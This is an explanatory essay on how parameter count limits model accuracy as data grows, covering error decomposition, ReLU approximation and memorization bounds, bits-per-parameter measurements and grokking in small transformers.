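# How parameter count limits small models as data grows, and when small transparent models keep up

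## Why should a model with few parameters fall behind as data grows?

In machine learning, a model is a formula that turns inputs into a prediction. It might predict a house's price from its floor area and age, or the next word of a sentence from the words so far. The formula contains numbers that must be chosen. A straight line, y = a + bx, has two, the intercept a and the slope b. A large language model has billions. Training automatically chooses these numbers from examples. The numbers it may change are called trainable parameters, and the designer may hold others fixed. A loss function scores each prediction against the true outcome, most simply by squaring the difference. Training searches for the parameter values with the lowest average loss on the examples.

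A low loss on those examples is weak evidence that a formula will predict new ones well, since a flexible formula can fit the accidents of its training set. People usually care about the test error, which is the average loss on new examples from the same source. A learning curve plots test error against the number of training examples. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines it as an average over many training sets of each size, because any single set may be unrepresentative. The paper also distinguishes it from the training curve, which tracks the error over the optimisation steps of one training run. A model can stop improving on one curve without having reached its limit on the other.

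It is roughly true that a larger model must overtake one with few parameters once there is enough data, because the smaller model can learn only so much. Splitting the test error into its components helps show when this is exactly true.

### Where the error comes from

Call the set of all functions that a formula can produce, as its parameters range over every allowed value, its function class. For y = a + bx the class is all straight lines. Capacity, in this setting, means the range of functions in the class. Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who founded statistical learning theory in the 1970s, compared three functions: the best predictor of any kind, the best predictor in the class, and the one that training actually picks from n examples. The expected test error of the last one then splits into three parts:

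expected test error = irreducible loss + approximation error + estimation error

The irreducible loss is the error of the best predictor of any kind. Two houses with the same floor area and age can sell at different prices, so no formula that uses only area and age can predict both prices exactly. The approximation error is the extra error of the best function in the class, compared with the best predictor of any kind. The estimation error is the further error that comes from choosing the parameters with a finite sample. The equation follows from adding these parts, because the intermediate terms cancel.

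Only the estimation error depends on n. More sales records will show how widely prices scatter, but they won't reduce the scatter (measuring something new about each house could, though that changes the inputs and hence the problem). More records don't reduce the approximation error either, because its definition already assumes the best possible parameters. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, call it a systematic quantity for this reason. The estimation error shrinks because the average loss on a large sample is close to the average loss on new examples, so the parameter values that look best on the sample are close to the best ones. For models linear in d parameters, Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, give an elementary upper bound on the estimation error of a constant times √(d/n), which rises with more parameters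 and falls with more data. Under better conditions, the bound falls almost as fast as d/n.

All this assumes that training finds the lowest loss on the sample. Bottou and Bousquet add a fourth part, the optimisation error, to account for how much worse predictions are when training stops short of that.

Many textbooks give a similar explanation in terms of bias and variance. For squared loss, *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) states the usual identity, in which expected error equals squared bias plus variance plus irreducible noise. Bias here is the gap between the truth and the model's average prediction over many training sets. For ordinary least squares, bias matches approximation error and variance matches estimation error, but Brown and Ali show that this does not hold in general. The average of several one-step functions can have more steps than any of them, so it may fit better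 than the best member of the class. In Brown and Ali's experiment with decision trees of growing depth, the bias fell to zero after depth 6 while the approximation error stayed above zero, so the trees still could not represent the truth even though their bias was zero.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that a larger model must outperform a small one on the same task is as follows.

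1. The small model's class has an approximation error above zero on the task.
2. The larger model's class has a lower approximation error.
3. Training finds a nearly best member of each class, given the data.
4. The data grow until the estimation error of both models is negligible.

Therefore, with enough data, the larger model has the lower test error.

The conclusion does follow. Write A for approximation error and e(n) for estimation error after n examples. The irreducible loss is the same for both models and drops out, so the small model's test error exceeds the larger one's by

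(A_small − A_large) − (e_large(n) − e_small(n)).

The first bracket is a fixed positive number and the second goes to zero, so past some n the difference stays positive. The n at which it turns positive is the crossover point. The second premise implies the first, because it puts the small model's approximation error above the larger model's, which cannot be negative. The first premise still matters on its own because it explains the plateau, where the small model's learning curve flattens out above the irreducible loss whether or not anyone builds a larger model.

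### A straight line against a quadratic

Suppose x is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and y equals x² plus random noise with mean zero and variance 4. The small model is a straight line with two parameters. The larger one is a quadratic, y = a + bx + cx², with three. Both use squared loss, so the irreducible loss is the noise variance, 4.

The best straight line is flat because x² is symmetric around zero. Its height is the average of x², which is 1/3, so its approximation error is the variance of x². The average of x⁴ is 1/5, so the variance is 1/5 − (1/3)² = 4/45, or about 0.089. No amount of data will bring the line's excess error below that. The quadratic can match x² exactly (a = 0, b = 0, c = 1), so it has no approximation error.

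The estimation error is given by the number of parameters times the noise variance, divided by the number of examples n, a formula that Bach (2020) proves for least squares in *Learning theory from first principles*. The noise in n examples is a list of n independent numbers. Least squares replaces the observed outcomes with the nearest list of outcomes that the model can produce. For a model with d parameters, those lists form a flat d-dimensional space inside an n-dimensional one, so the model fits the noise in d of the n directions. The squared noise in each direction averages one noise variance, so the total error is d times the noise variance, and dividing by n gives the error per example.

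With noise variance 4, the line has an excess error of about 4/45 + 8/n and the quadratic about 12/n. These are equal when 4/n = 4/45, so n = 45.

| Training examples | Excess error, line | Excess error, quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.489 | 0.600 |
| 45 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| 200 | 0.129 | 0.060 |
| 1,000 | 0.097 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 0.090 | 0.001 |

With fewer than 45 examples, the straight line predicts better than the quadratic, even though the quadratic is the correct model. Fitting the quadratic's third parameter to so few examples adds more error from noise than modeling the curvature removes.

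The figure of 45 is approximate. Bach's formula is exact when the new outcomes come at the same input points as the training data and the model class contains the true function, but here the inputs are random and no line matches the true function. Bach ran simulations close to this example, with a quadratic target, inputs uniform on [−1, 1] and a polynomial with six parameters. The formula matched the measured excess error at every sample size when the inputs were fixed, but only at large n when they were random. The curvature that the line misses also acts as a little extra noise, which raises the line's estimation error from 8/n to about 8.2/n. Viering and Loog describe a general version of this correction, in which an effective number of parameters replaces the plain count when the class does not contain the true function. Allowing for both the random inputs and the missed curvature puts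 the crossover point in the high forties, close to the simple formula's 45.

Noise doesn't change which model ends up ahead, but it can delay the crossover beyond the size of any dataset that anyone will collect. By the same algebra, the crossover point is the number of extra parameters times the noise variance, divided by the gap in approximation error. In this example, that is 11.25 times the noise variance, so a variance of 16 puts the crossover at 180 examples and a variance of 100 puts it at 1,125. With no noise, three distinct points determine the quadratic exactly.

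The quadratic's advantage may also be small. With infinite data, the line has a total error of 4.089 and the quadratic 4.000, a difference of about 2 percent. Someone who looked only at total error could easily call the two models equally good.

### Where the premises can fail

The first premise fails when the small class contains the true function. The model y = cx², whose only parameter is c, has no approximation error here and an estimation error of only 4/n, so it beats the line and the quadratic at every sample size. We therefore need to know something about the task, not just the parameter count, to tell whether the premise holds.

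A larger parameter count also doesn't guarantee a lower approximation error. If the larger class includes the smaller one, its approximation error cannot be higher, but it may be the same. Adding x³, x⁵ and a hundred more odd powers to the straight line leaves the approximation error at 4/45, because odd powers, like the slope, don't help fit a symmetric curve. The extra parameters only fit noise. If neither class includes the other, the one with more parameters can even have the higher approximation error.

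"Nearly best", in the third premise, has to mean that any difference in optimisation error is smaller than the gap in approximation error. This is easy to arrange for least squares, but it is a real assumption for neural networks. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* that analyses which balance approximation against estimation often assume exact minimisation of the training loss. Bottou and Bousquet point out that the assumption can fail when computing time runs out before the data do, because a larger class takes longer to train and the larger model may have to use fewer examples or a less precise search. It can also fail for the small model. If training leaves a small network at a poor setting, its error will level off above its own approximation error, and the error alone will look just like a lack of capacity.

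The fourth premise fails most often in practice. A hospital with only 300 patients can't keep adding new ones to its training set. The new examples must also come from the same source as the training data, since more data from the wrong source only makes the model fit that source more precisely. Even with the right source, a learning curve need not fall steadily to its limit. Viering and Loog collect cases in which the average test error rises over some range as the training set grows. The learning curves of real models cross in some comparisons, but not all.

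The formula in the worked example counts a full noise variance for every parameter, but extra parameters do not always add that much error. For ridge regression, which penalises large parameter values, Bach derives an upper bound on excess error that does not include the number of parameters. Jiao and colleagues review similar bounds for neural networks that limit the size of the weights instead of their number. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2018) reports experiments in which bias and variance both fell as networks grew wider. The argument's conclusion still holds in such cases, but the larger model may lead from the start, with no crossover point.

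### Small, lightly trained and transparent

Being small, having few trained parameters and being transparent are separate properties, and less simple models can have some without the others. People often treat them as one, perhaps because a straight line has all three.

A small model, meaning one with few parameters in total, can still be opaque. *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to explain what neural networks compute. One network with 432 parameters finds the position of the second-largest number in a list of ten with 95.3 percent accuracy. ARC's researchers put substantial effort into understanding it but did not fully succeed. The largest network in the collection that they believe they more or less understand has 32 parameters.

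A model has few trained parameters when training can change only a few of its numbers, however many it contains. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, froze all of them, and trained 13 added numbers that adjust its weights. Accuracy on a set of school-level maths word problems rose from 76 to 91 percent. The result is not a 13-parameter model in the sense that a straight line is a two-parameter model, because the frozen parameters still do most of the computing. They also help determine which functions the 13 numbers can reach, and the argument depends on the approximation error of that class of functions.

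A transparent model is one whose computation a person can follow directly. *BAM* (2026) gives the example of a disease-risk score that adds up a constant and one score per input, such as body mass index, so a doctor can see what each input contributed. A transparent model need not be small. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) applies an explainable boosting machine to the sideways movement of ground. This kind of model builds its scores from a long series of decision trees. In the basic version, each tree uses only one input, so the trees for that input add up to a single curve that a person can read off a chart.

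The four premises don't involve readability. If a well-trained transparent model falls behind as data grows, the reason is that models of its class can't represent some pattern in the task. For example, if a high body mass index were dangerous only in older patients, a model that adds separate scores for age and body mass index couldn't represent that.

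## What do theorems say a network of a given size cannot do?

Algebra gave the approximation errors of the straight-line and quadratic classes. Nobody can calculate this error for a neural network on a real task, because nobody knows the true function or the best weights. Mathematicians instead take a large collection of possible target functions and prove how well a network of a given size can approximate the hardest one. Their results are the formal evidence for the argument's first two premises, that the small model's class has an approximation error above zero and that the larger model's class has a lower one.

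Most of these theorems concern ReLU networks, which consist of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. With a single input, the network's graph is a chain of straight segments. Below, W is the number of trainable weights, including the constants, and depth is the number of layers. This part of the theory involves no noise or dataset, so the error is the largest gap between the network's output and the target at any input.

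### Smooth targets

Suppose the target function takes d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and that its values and its derivatives up to order s all stay between −1 and 1. For s = 1, this limits how steep the function can be, so it may have corners but no jumps. For s = 2, it also limits how fast the slope can change, which rules out corners. Functions with a larger s are easier to approximate because their behaviour at one point more tightly constrains their values nearby.

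One way to approximate such a function is to divide the input space into small cells of side h and use a polynomial in each cell. A polynomial that matches the function's value and its first s − 1 derivatives at one point in the cell has an error of about h^s. There are about (1/h)^d cells, and each needs a fixed number of coefficients, so W grows like (1/h)^d and the error falls like W^(−s/d). *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2017) constructs ReLU networks that do this, though they are larger by a logarithmic factor.

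DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that no formula with W parameters, neural network or not, can beat this rate if the parameters vary continuously with the target, so that a small change in the target never makes them jump. For each such formula, the error on some function in the class is at least a constant times W^(−s/d).

To see why, place W + 1 separate bumps in the input space, each pointing up or down. Making a bump m times narrower multiplies its s-th derivative by m^s, so a narrow bump has to be low to stay in the class. With W + 1 bumps, each is about W^(−1/d) wide and at most about W^(−s/d) high. The patterns in which at least one bump has full height form a W-dimensional surface shaped like a sphere. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous assignment of W numbers to each point on such a surface gives some pair of opposite points the same numbers. Some pattern and its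 upside-down version therefore share the same parameters and the same output, which differs from at least one of them by at least the full height of a bump.

### Labelling a grid

Requiring the weights to vary continuously with the target is a strong condition. Yarotsky notes that even for shallow networks, the best weights generally jump as the target changes. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of capacity based on counting yes/no labellings, gives a limit that holds without this condition.

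A model becomes a yes/no classifier if outputs above some threshold count as "yes" and the rest as "no". The model shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some setting of its parameters produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the model shatters. The straight line a + bx shatters any two points but no three, because it can't produce "yes" at both ends and "no" in the middle. The quadratic a + bx + cx² can, so it shatters three points, but it can't shatter four because it can't alternate between "yes" and "no" across them. For these two models, the VC dimension equals the number of parameters.

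The VC dimension can be much larger for ReLU networks. Goldberg and Jerrum showed in 1995 that it is at most a constant times W², where W is the number of weights. The bound holds because, for fixed inputs, the outputs are piecewise polynomials in the weights, and such polynomials can produce only a limited number of sign patterns. Bartlett and colleagues later tightened the bound to a constant times W × depth × log W.

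Yarotsky turned this into a limit on accuracy. Take a grid with m points along each side, or m^d points in all, and at each point put either a bump or nothing. As before, the bumps can be about 1/m^s high. Each yes/no labelling of the grid then corresponds to a pattern of bumps, and every such pattern is a function in the class. Suppose a network can approximate every function in the class to within a third of a bump's height. Its output at a grid point is then above half a bump's height exactly when there is a bump there, so thresholding the output at that level produces every labelling. The network therefore shatters the grid, and its VC dimension is at least m^d. But the VC dimension is also at most a constant times W². Once m is a little larger than W^(2/d), m^d exceeds that bound, so the network's error on some pattern must be at least a third of a bump's height, which is of order W^(−2s/d).

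The new limit has twice the exponent of the old one, so it does not rule out networks that do much better than W^(−s/d), but such networks would have to be very deep. If the depth grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the required accuracy, Yarotsky's argument with the depth-dependent bound gives W^(−s/d) again, apart from logarithmic factors.

### What very deep networks do with their weights

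*Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2018) proves that networks of constant width, whose depth grows in proportion to W, can reach the faster rate for functions with s = 1. *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Siegel, 2024) proves that the rate can be reached for every s above zero, for both average and largest gaps.

Yarotsky's network stores many numbers in one weight. It first uses some of its weights for a coarse approximation. It then divides the space of inputs into patches and corrects the remaining error in each patch on a much finer grid. The corrections are rounded so that neighbouring values differ by −1, 0 or 1, which makes the correction for a patch a string of three-valued digits. These digits form a single base-3 number, which the network stores as one weight. To read the digits back, the network repeatedly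 multiplies by 3 and takes off the whole-number part as the next digit. Each digit takes a few layers to read, which is why the network has to be so deep.

At the fastest rate, each of roughly W weights holds roughly W digits. Leaving constants aside, a network with 1,000 weights would need about 1,000 base-3 digits in each weight, or nearly 1,600 bits. Ordinary software uses 16 or 32 bits per weight. The weights also change discontinuously with the target, because as the target changes gradually, a rounded correction stays the same and then switches to another value, making the weight that encodes it jump.

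*On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions* (Yang, 2024) connects the two rates by letting both width and depth vary. The error is of order (width × depth)^(−2s/d) when both are large enough. A fully connected network has about W = width² × depth weights, so the error is also of order (W × depth)^(−s/d). Constant depth gives the slower rate, W^(−s/d), and depth proportional to W gives the faster rate, W^(−2s/d).

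For a target with eight inputs and two derivatives, the slower rate is W^(−1/4) and the faster one W^(−1/2).

| Cut in the largest gap | Weights needed, slower rate | Weights needed, faster rate |
|---|---|---|
| to 1/2 | 16 times as many | 4 times as many |
| to 1/4 | 256 times | 16 times |
| to 1/10 | 10,000 times | 100 times |

For squared loss the exponents double, so halving the approximation error takes 4 times the weights at the slower rate and twice the weights at the faster one. (The exponents in the scaling laws of language models come from fits to training runs, not from these theorems.)

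Together, the upper and lower bounds support both premises for at least some targets. Every network with W weights has a target in the class on which its error stays above a known positive level. The guaranteed error of larger networks shrinks towards zero for every target in the class, so a large enough network must beat the small one on that target. But the constants in the two bounds differ, so the larger network may need to be many times the size of the small one. The theorems don't guarantee that a network with 10 percent more weights will do any better.

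### Fitting arbitrary labels

A list of unrelated facts is a purer test of how much a network can store than a smooth function is, because the list has no pattern to exploit. Suppose we have N examples with arbitrary labels. How many weights does a network need to reproduce every label exactly?

A ReLU network with W weights has a VC dimension of at most order W², so memorizing N examples with arbitrary labels takes at least on the order of √N weights. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) showed in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that about √N weights are also enough, apart from logarithmic factors. Their theorem assumes that the set of labels is finite and that the examples lie in a bounded region, at least some minimum distance apart. Their network is 12 units wide and about √N layers deep.

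For a million examples, the network works roughly as a lookup table. The first layers map every example to a position on a line, with the positions at least 2 apart. The network divides the line into about 1,000 stretches with about 1,000 examples in each. For each stretch it stores two very large whole numbers, one listing the rounded positions of its examples and the other listing their labels, which makes about 2,000 numbers in total. Given an input, the network finds the right stretch, steps through the list of positions until one matches, and outputs the label at the same place in the second list.

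Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved a similar result for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens and combines information across them with a mechanism called attention. It needs only about √N parameters to give one label to each of N sequences, and the length of the sequences hardly matters. Their construction gives each token a number, chosen so that different sequences have different averages. A single attention layer computes these averages, which then serve as keys to a lookup table like Vardi's. If each of the n tokens in every sequence needs its own label, about √(nN) parameters are enough. Kajitsuka and Sato proved that this many are also necessary for a simplified form of attention, but left open whether they are necessary for the usual form.

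*Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Siegel, 2024) describes other conditions, under which these savings disappear. If the labels can be any real numbers, the network needs a number of weights proportional to N, because its outputs on N examples must be able to reach every point of an N-dimensional space, and changing W weights moves them through at most W dimensions. Vardi and colleagues avoid this requirement by accepting a small error in each label, and the number of extra weights they need grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy.

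The number of parameters needed also depends on how close together the examples can be. Sontag proved in 1997 that a network able to fit yes/no labels on any N distinct points, however close together, needs at least (N − 1)/2 parameters. Siegel showed that a ReLU network still needs at least N/6 parameters if the points are guaranteed to be separated by a distance exponentially small in N. A number of parameters proportional to N is always enough, because a network can map the points to a line and connect their labels with straight segments.

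### Counting bits instead of parameters

In these theorems, 2,000 parameters can hold a million unrelated facts because each parameter is a real number, which can have as many digits as the construction needs.

Suppose instead that each of the W weights has B bits. A network with fixed wiring then has at most 2^(W × B) different settings. A million yes/no labels can come in 2^1,000,000 combinations, and each needs its own setting, so W × B must be at least a million. A thousand weights would need at least 1,000 bits each, while a network with 16-bit weights would need at least 62,500 of them. Vardi and colleagues proved that, for N labels, networks can use anywhere from about N weights with a few bits each to about √N weights with about √N bits each, with the total staying near N bits, apart from logarithmic factors. Kajitsuka and Sato reach the same total for transformers. When √N weights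 are not enough, the data themselves contain far more than N bits, either because they include arbitrary real numbers, which have infinitely many digits, or because some points are exponentially close, and telling them apart takes a number of digits proportional to N for each position.

The same count explains the two rates for smooth functions. Siegel recalls a classical result that b bits can describe every function in the class with an error of order b^(−s/d), and that no method using b bits can do better. A very deep network with W weights of about W bits each has about W² bits, which allows an error of order W^(−2s/d). Computers use a fixed number of bits per weight, so the total is proportional to W and the error can't shrink faster than W^(−s/d) at any depth. This limit doesn't depend on any assumption about continuity.

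*Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (Cheng, Wang and Wang, 2026) proves that a network with d + 1 hidden units can approximate any continuous function of d inputs to any accuracy if the ReLU is replaced with a specially designed function that can look up digits. For eight inputs, the network has 9 hidden units and 27 parameters. Nearly all its information about the target is stored in one whole number. For eight-input targets with s = 1, each halving of the error makes that number about 256 times longer. In the paper's tests on functions of two and three inputs, the number grew to around 10 million bits.

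The number of bits in a model limits what it can represent. The number of parameters also sets a limit when their precision is fixed, but not in general. How many bits a trained network actually stores in each parameter has to be measured.

The constructions also rely on weights set by hand, and Vardi and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training could find them. Training often fails to find even much less unusual solutions. For example, *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) notes that a badly chosen learning rate can stop a transformer from memorising a dataset it has the capacity to hold. The lower bounds apply to every setting of the weights, so they hold regardless of how the network is trained.

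### One target instead of the worst one

The lower bounds have a different weakness, which matters more when comparing two models on a real task. They guarantee that each network approximates some target in the class badly, but they don't show that predicting house prices or the next word of a sentence is such a target. The badly approximated target may also differ between network sizes.

Yarotsky proved a limit for a single function that stays hard as the required accuracy rises, but it is far weaker. For eight inputs and two derivatives, it does not rule out halving the error with only about 36 percent more units, whereas at the slower rate halving the error takes 16 times the weights.

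Many individual targets, such as the curve x² from the last section, are much easier to approximate than the worst case. Yarotsky approximates x² between 0 and 1 by adding up sawtooth waves, each with twice as many teeth as the one before. Each extra wave adds a fixed number of weights to the network and cuts the error to a quarter of its previous value. With ten waves, the error is about 0.00000024. Unlike the one-parameter model cx², no ReLU network can match the curve exactly, because straight segments can't form a curve, so the first premise holds for every ReLU network. But the approximation error is so small that in practice it would never determine which of two models predicts better.

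A target may also depend on only some of its inputs. If only two of the eight inputs matter, a network can ignore the other six, and d is effectively 2. For a target with two derivatives, the slower rate then improves from W^(−1/4) to W^(−1), so halving the error takes twice as many weights instead of 16 times as many.

*Memorization With Neural Nets* (Dirksen, Finke and Genzel, 2024) gives a similar result on how large a network is needed to fit the labels of a particular two-class dataset. The paper covers each class with balls that stay clear of the boundary between the classes, with large balls far from the boundary and small ones near it. The size of the resulting network depends on the number and size of the balls and on the distance between the classes, but not on the number of examples. If the labels are random, nearly every example may need its own ball, and the network has to grow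 with the dataset. If the classes form two well-separated clumps, a few balls cover everything, and the network can stay the same small size as more examples are added.

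## How much information can each parameter store?

The theorems don't determine how many bits ordinary training stores in each parameter. To measure this, researchers train models on data without patterns, such as random strings or invented facts. A model can predict such data only by memorising it, so the quality of its predictions shows how many bits it has stored. In this section, a model's capacity means the number of bits it has stored.

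### Counting the bits

Identifying an item chosen at random from a list of 2,048 takes 11 yes/no questions, because 2,048 is 2 to the power of 11, so the item carries 11 bits. If a model gives the correct item a probability of p, someone with the model can encode the item in −log₂ p bits. At a probability of 1/2, the code needs one bit instead of 11, which saves 10 bits. The total saving over the whole dataset is the amount of information the model stores.

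Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, applied this method to strings of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which carry 704 bits each. They trained small transformers, with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on datasets of increasing size. The total that a model stored rose with the dataset and then levelled off, and they took the highest total as the model's capacity. It averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit training and 3.83 with 32-bit training, and the paper's headline figure is 3.6. Doubling the precision therefore raised capacity by only 9 percent. (The paper also trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but only to check a formula for how easily an outsider can tell whether a text was in the training set.)

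Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used biographies of invented people instead. Each person's employer is one of 263 companies, which takes about 8 bits to specify, and their birth date is one of 67,200, which takes about 16. Adding the birth city, university, field of study and pronoun brings the total to 47.6 bits per person, plus 4 to 14 for the name, depending on how many people the dataset contains. Stock phrases such as "She was employed in" are not included in the total.

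The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. Each appearance of a fact in the training data, usually in new wording, counted as one exposure, so a single pass through the data could include many exposures to the same fact. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, the best rate was about 1 bit per parameter. With some further training, the models could answer questions such as when a given person was born, which shows that they hadn't just memorised sentences.

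At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters can hold 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes, of facts. That is an eighth of the space its weights take up at 16 bits each, and would cover about 40 million of the invented people. Their biographies would take up far more than 250 megabytes as text, since a biography of over 300 characters contains only 6 or 7 bytes of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit into 7 billion parameters.

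These are best cases, because the training data contained only useful facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven junk tokens for every useful one, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than without the junk. Even with 1,000 exposures to each fact, they stored 1.3 times less than models given 100 exposures and no junk. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage cut the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, so much of the loss came from models failing to distinguish useful passages from junk.

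Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured a much lower rate, 0.785 bits per parameter. Each of their examples paired four random tokens with a label chosen at random from 115, so each correctly learned label accounted for about 6.8 bits.

| Study | What counts as stored | Parameters in the models | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | every token of a random string | 100,000 to 20 million | about 3.6 |
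| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | names and personal facts | 1 million to 500 million | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | names and personal facts | 1 million to 500 million | about 1 |
| Song and Ye | labels only | 5,500 to 21,000 | about 0.8 |

### Why the figures differ

The amount of training explains some of the spread, since Allen-Zhu and Li got both their rates from the same kinds of models and data. Architecture also matters more when training is short. After 1,000 exposures, several transformer designs came close to 2 bits per parameter, including one without the feed-forward layers that many researchers regard as the main store of facts. After 100 exposures, removing those layers cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.

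What the researchers count probably matters too. Song and Ye's models had to tell thousands of random inputs apart to give the right labels, but whatever they stored to do so doesn't count. What Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to learn about how English sentences work doesn't count either. In the random strings, every token counts.

Song and Ye also trained their models in a way that discourages memorising. They used strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They stopped after at most 5,000 passes through the data. The studies differ in all these ways at once, so we can't say how much each difference contributes.

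Each of these figures is a rate that some training procedure reached, and a better procedure might store more. The only firm limit is the precision of the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li tested how much of that precision their models needed by rounding the weights after training. Rounding to 8 bits reduced capacity by almost nothing, even in models that were full, while rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. The facts therefore take up a quarter of what 8-bit weights could hold in principle, but these models can't simply do without the remaining precision.

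### What happens when a model is full

Real text has patterns, so a model that can't memorise any more can still improve by learning those patterns. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with web text. To separate memorising from general knowledge of the language, they compared each model with a reference model trained on much more text, and counted only the bits by which the model compressed the text further than the reference did.

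On small datasets, the models memorised their training text and predicted new text badly. Once the dataset contained more information than a model could hold, the model memorised a smaller proportion of it and began to predict new text better. This is an example of double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again. The authors suggest that a model has to share information between examples once it can no longer store each one separately. On the largest datasets, the models could complete passages from their training text about as often as passages they had never seen, so general patterns accounted for nearly all of the completions.

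A full model can therefore keep improving as data grows. Its capacity in bits limits how many unrelated facts it can hold, but we can't use that capacity to predict where its test error will level off.

A model can also generalise before it has used all its capacity. Song and Ye trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime number as hours do on a clock. The models trained on half of all possible questions and were tested on the other half. Many of the smaller models got the test questions right as soon as they had learned the training questions, although they had more than enough capacity to memorise the training answers. Larger models learned the training answers first and only later got the test questions right, a delay known as grokking.

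Song and Ye explain this by comparing two times. The memorisation time is the number of passes a model needs to learn random labels that contain as much information as the training set. The generalisation time is the number of passes it needs to answer unseen division questions. The shorter time should determine whether the model memorises or generalises first.

The memorisation time depended almost entirely on how much of the model's capacity the labels would fill. The fitted formula gives about 37 passes when the labels would fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they would fill half. The same labels fill less of a larger model's capacity, so it memorises them much sooner. The generalisation time also falls as models grow, but more slowly. Small models therefore generalise before they have time to memorise, while large ones memorise first.

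Ranking ten primes by the model size at which the two times were equal gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size at which grokking began (a rank correlation of 0.988). But grokking began in models about 32 percent smaller than predicted. The evidence comes from one family of tiny transformers on modular arithmetic, and the experiments that varied depth or the scale of the starting weights gave too few usable results to test the theory. The evidence is still enough to show that spare capacity alone doesn't make a model memorise.

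### Can the width grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts?

If every parameter stores about 2 bits, a model needs roughly twice as many parameters to store twice as many facts. In October 2026, *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* reported a result that seems to contradict this. The researchers used facts with three parts, such as (Paris, capital of, France), but chose the last part at random. With n entities and three relations, there are N = 3n facts, each worth log₂ n bits. For each N, they searched for the one-layer transformer with the smallest width, d, that could learn every fact, where d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token.

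For each dataset size, they ran 120 trials of settings such as the learning rate. They trained the model on every fact at every step, so it saw each fact up to 40,000 times, 40 times as many as in Allen-Zhu and Li's longest training.

The required width rose only from about 3 to 19 as N increased from 45 to 49,920. The best fit was d = 2.76 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.1, and a statistical test rejected power-law growth. When the authors tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier studies had done, the required width grew roughly as N to the power of 0.75, so poor tuning can evidently make a model look much closer to its capacity than it is.

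A transformer of this kind has 12d² + 15d parameters in its layer, or about 4,600 at the largest dataset size. The 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits, which would be 152 bits for each of those parameters. A 16-bit or 32-bit number can't hold that much, so most of the information must be stored outside the layer's parameters.

The embedding table gives every token its own row of d trainable parameters. Each entity in these experiments is a separate token, so the table grows with the dataset. At its largest, the table has 16,643 rows of 19 parameters, or about 316,000 parameters in total.

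| Facts | Width | Embedding table's share of parameters | Bits per parameter, without the table | Bits per parameter, with the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

When all parameters are counted, storage levels off at about 2.2 bits per parameter, so the result doesn't violate any information limit. A constant storage rate also predicts the logarithmic width. Each new entity adds three facts of log₂ n bits each and one row of d parameters to store them, so d must grow in proportion to log₂ n to keep the rate constant. At the largest dataset size, each entity adds 3 × 14 = 42 bits and 19 parameters, or about 2.2 bits per parameter.

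The total number of parameters grows slightly faster than the number of facts, because the list of possible objects for each fact also gets longer. The trained models also need far more parameters than the theoretical constructions, which store N facts in about √N parameters.

If the table holds most of the information, shrinking it should force the rest of the model to grow. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* includes an experiment that shrinks the table by going from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations, which keeps the number of facts at 9,216. The required width rose from 6 to 45. Dividing the bits by all the parameters gives about 2.2 bits per parameter at one end and 1.8 at the other. The same calculation for the paper's experiments with 1 to 16 layers gives between 1.9 and 2.4.

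Ordinary language models have a fixed vocabulary and build names out of several tokens, so new facts don't add rows to the embedding table. The paper does not test whether the logarithmic rule holds in that case. The rule could not hold indefinitely with a fixed table, because a width that grew only as log N would eventually require each parameter to store more bits than it contains.

Even after longer training, with 40,000 exposures and careful tuning, these models stored about as much per parameter as Allen-Zhu and Li's. This makes it less likely that their figure of 2 bits per parameter was just a result of stopping training too early.

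### Does storage follow parameters or computation?

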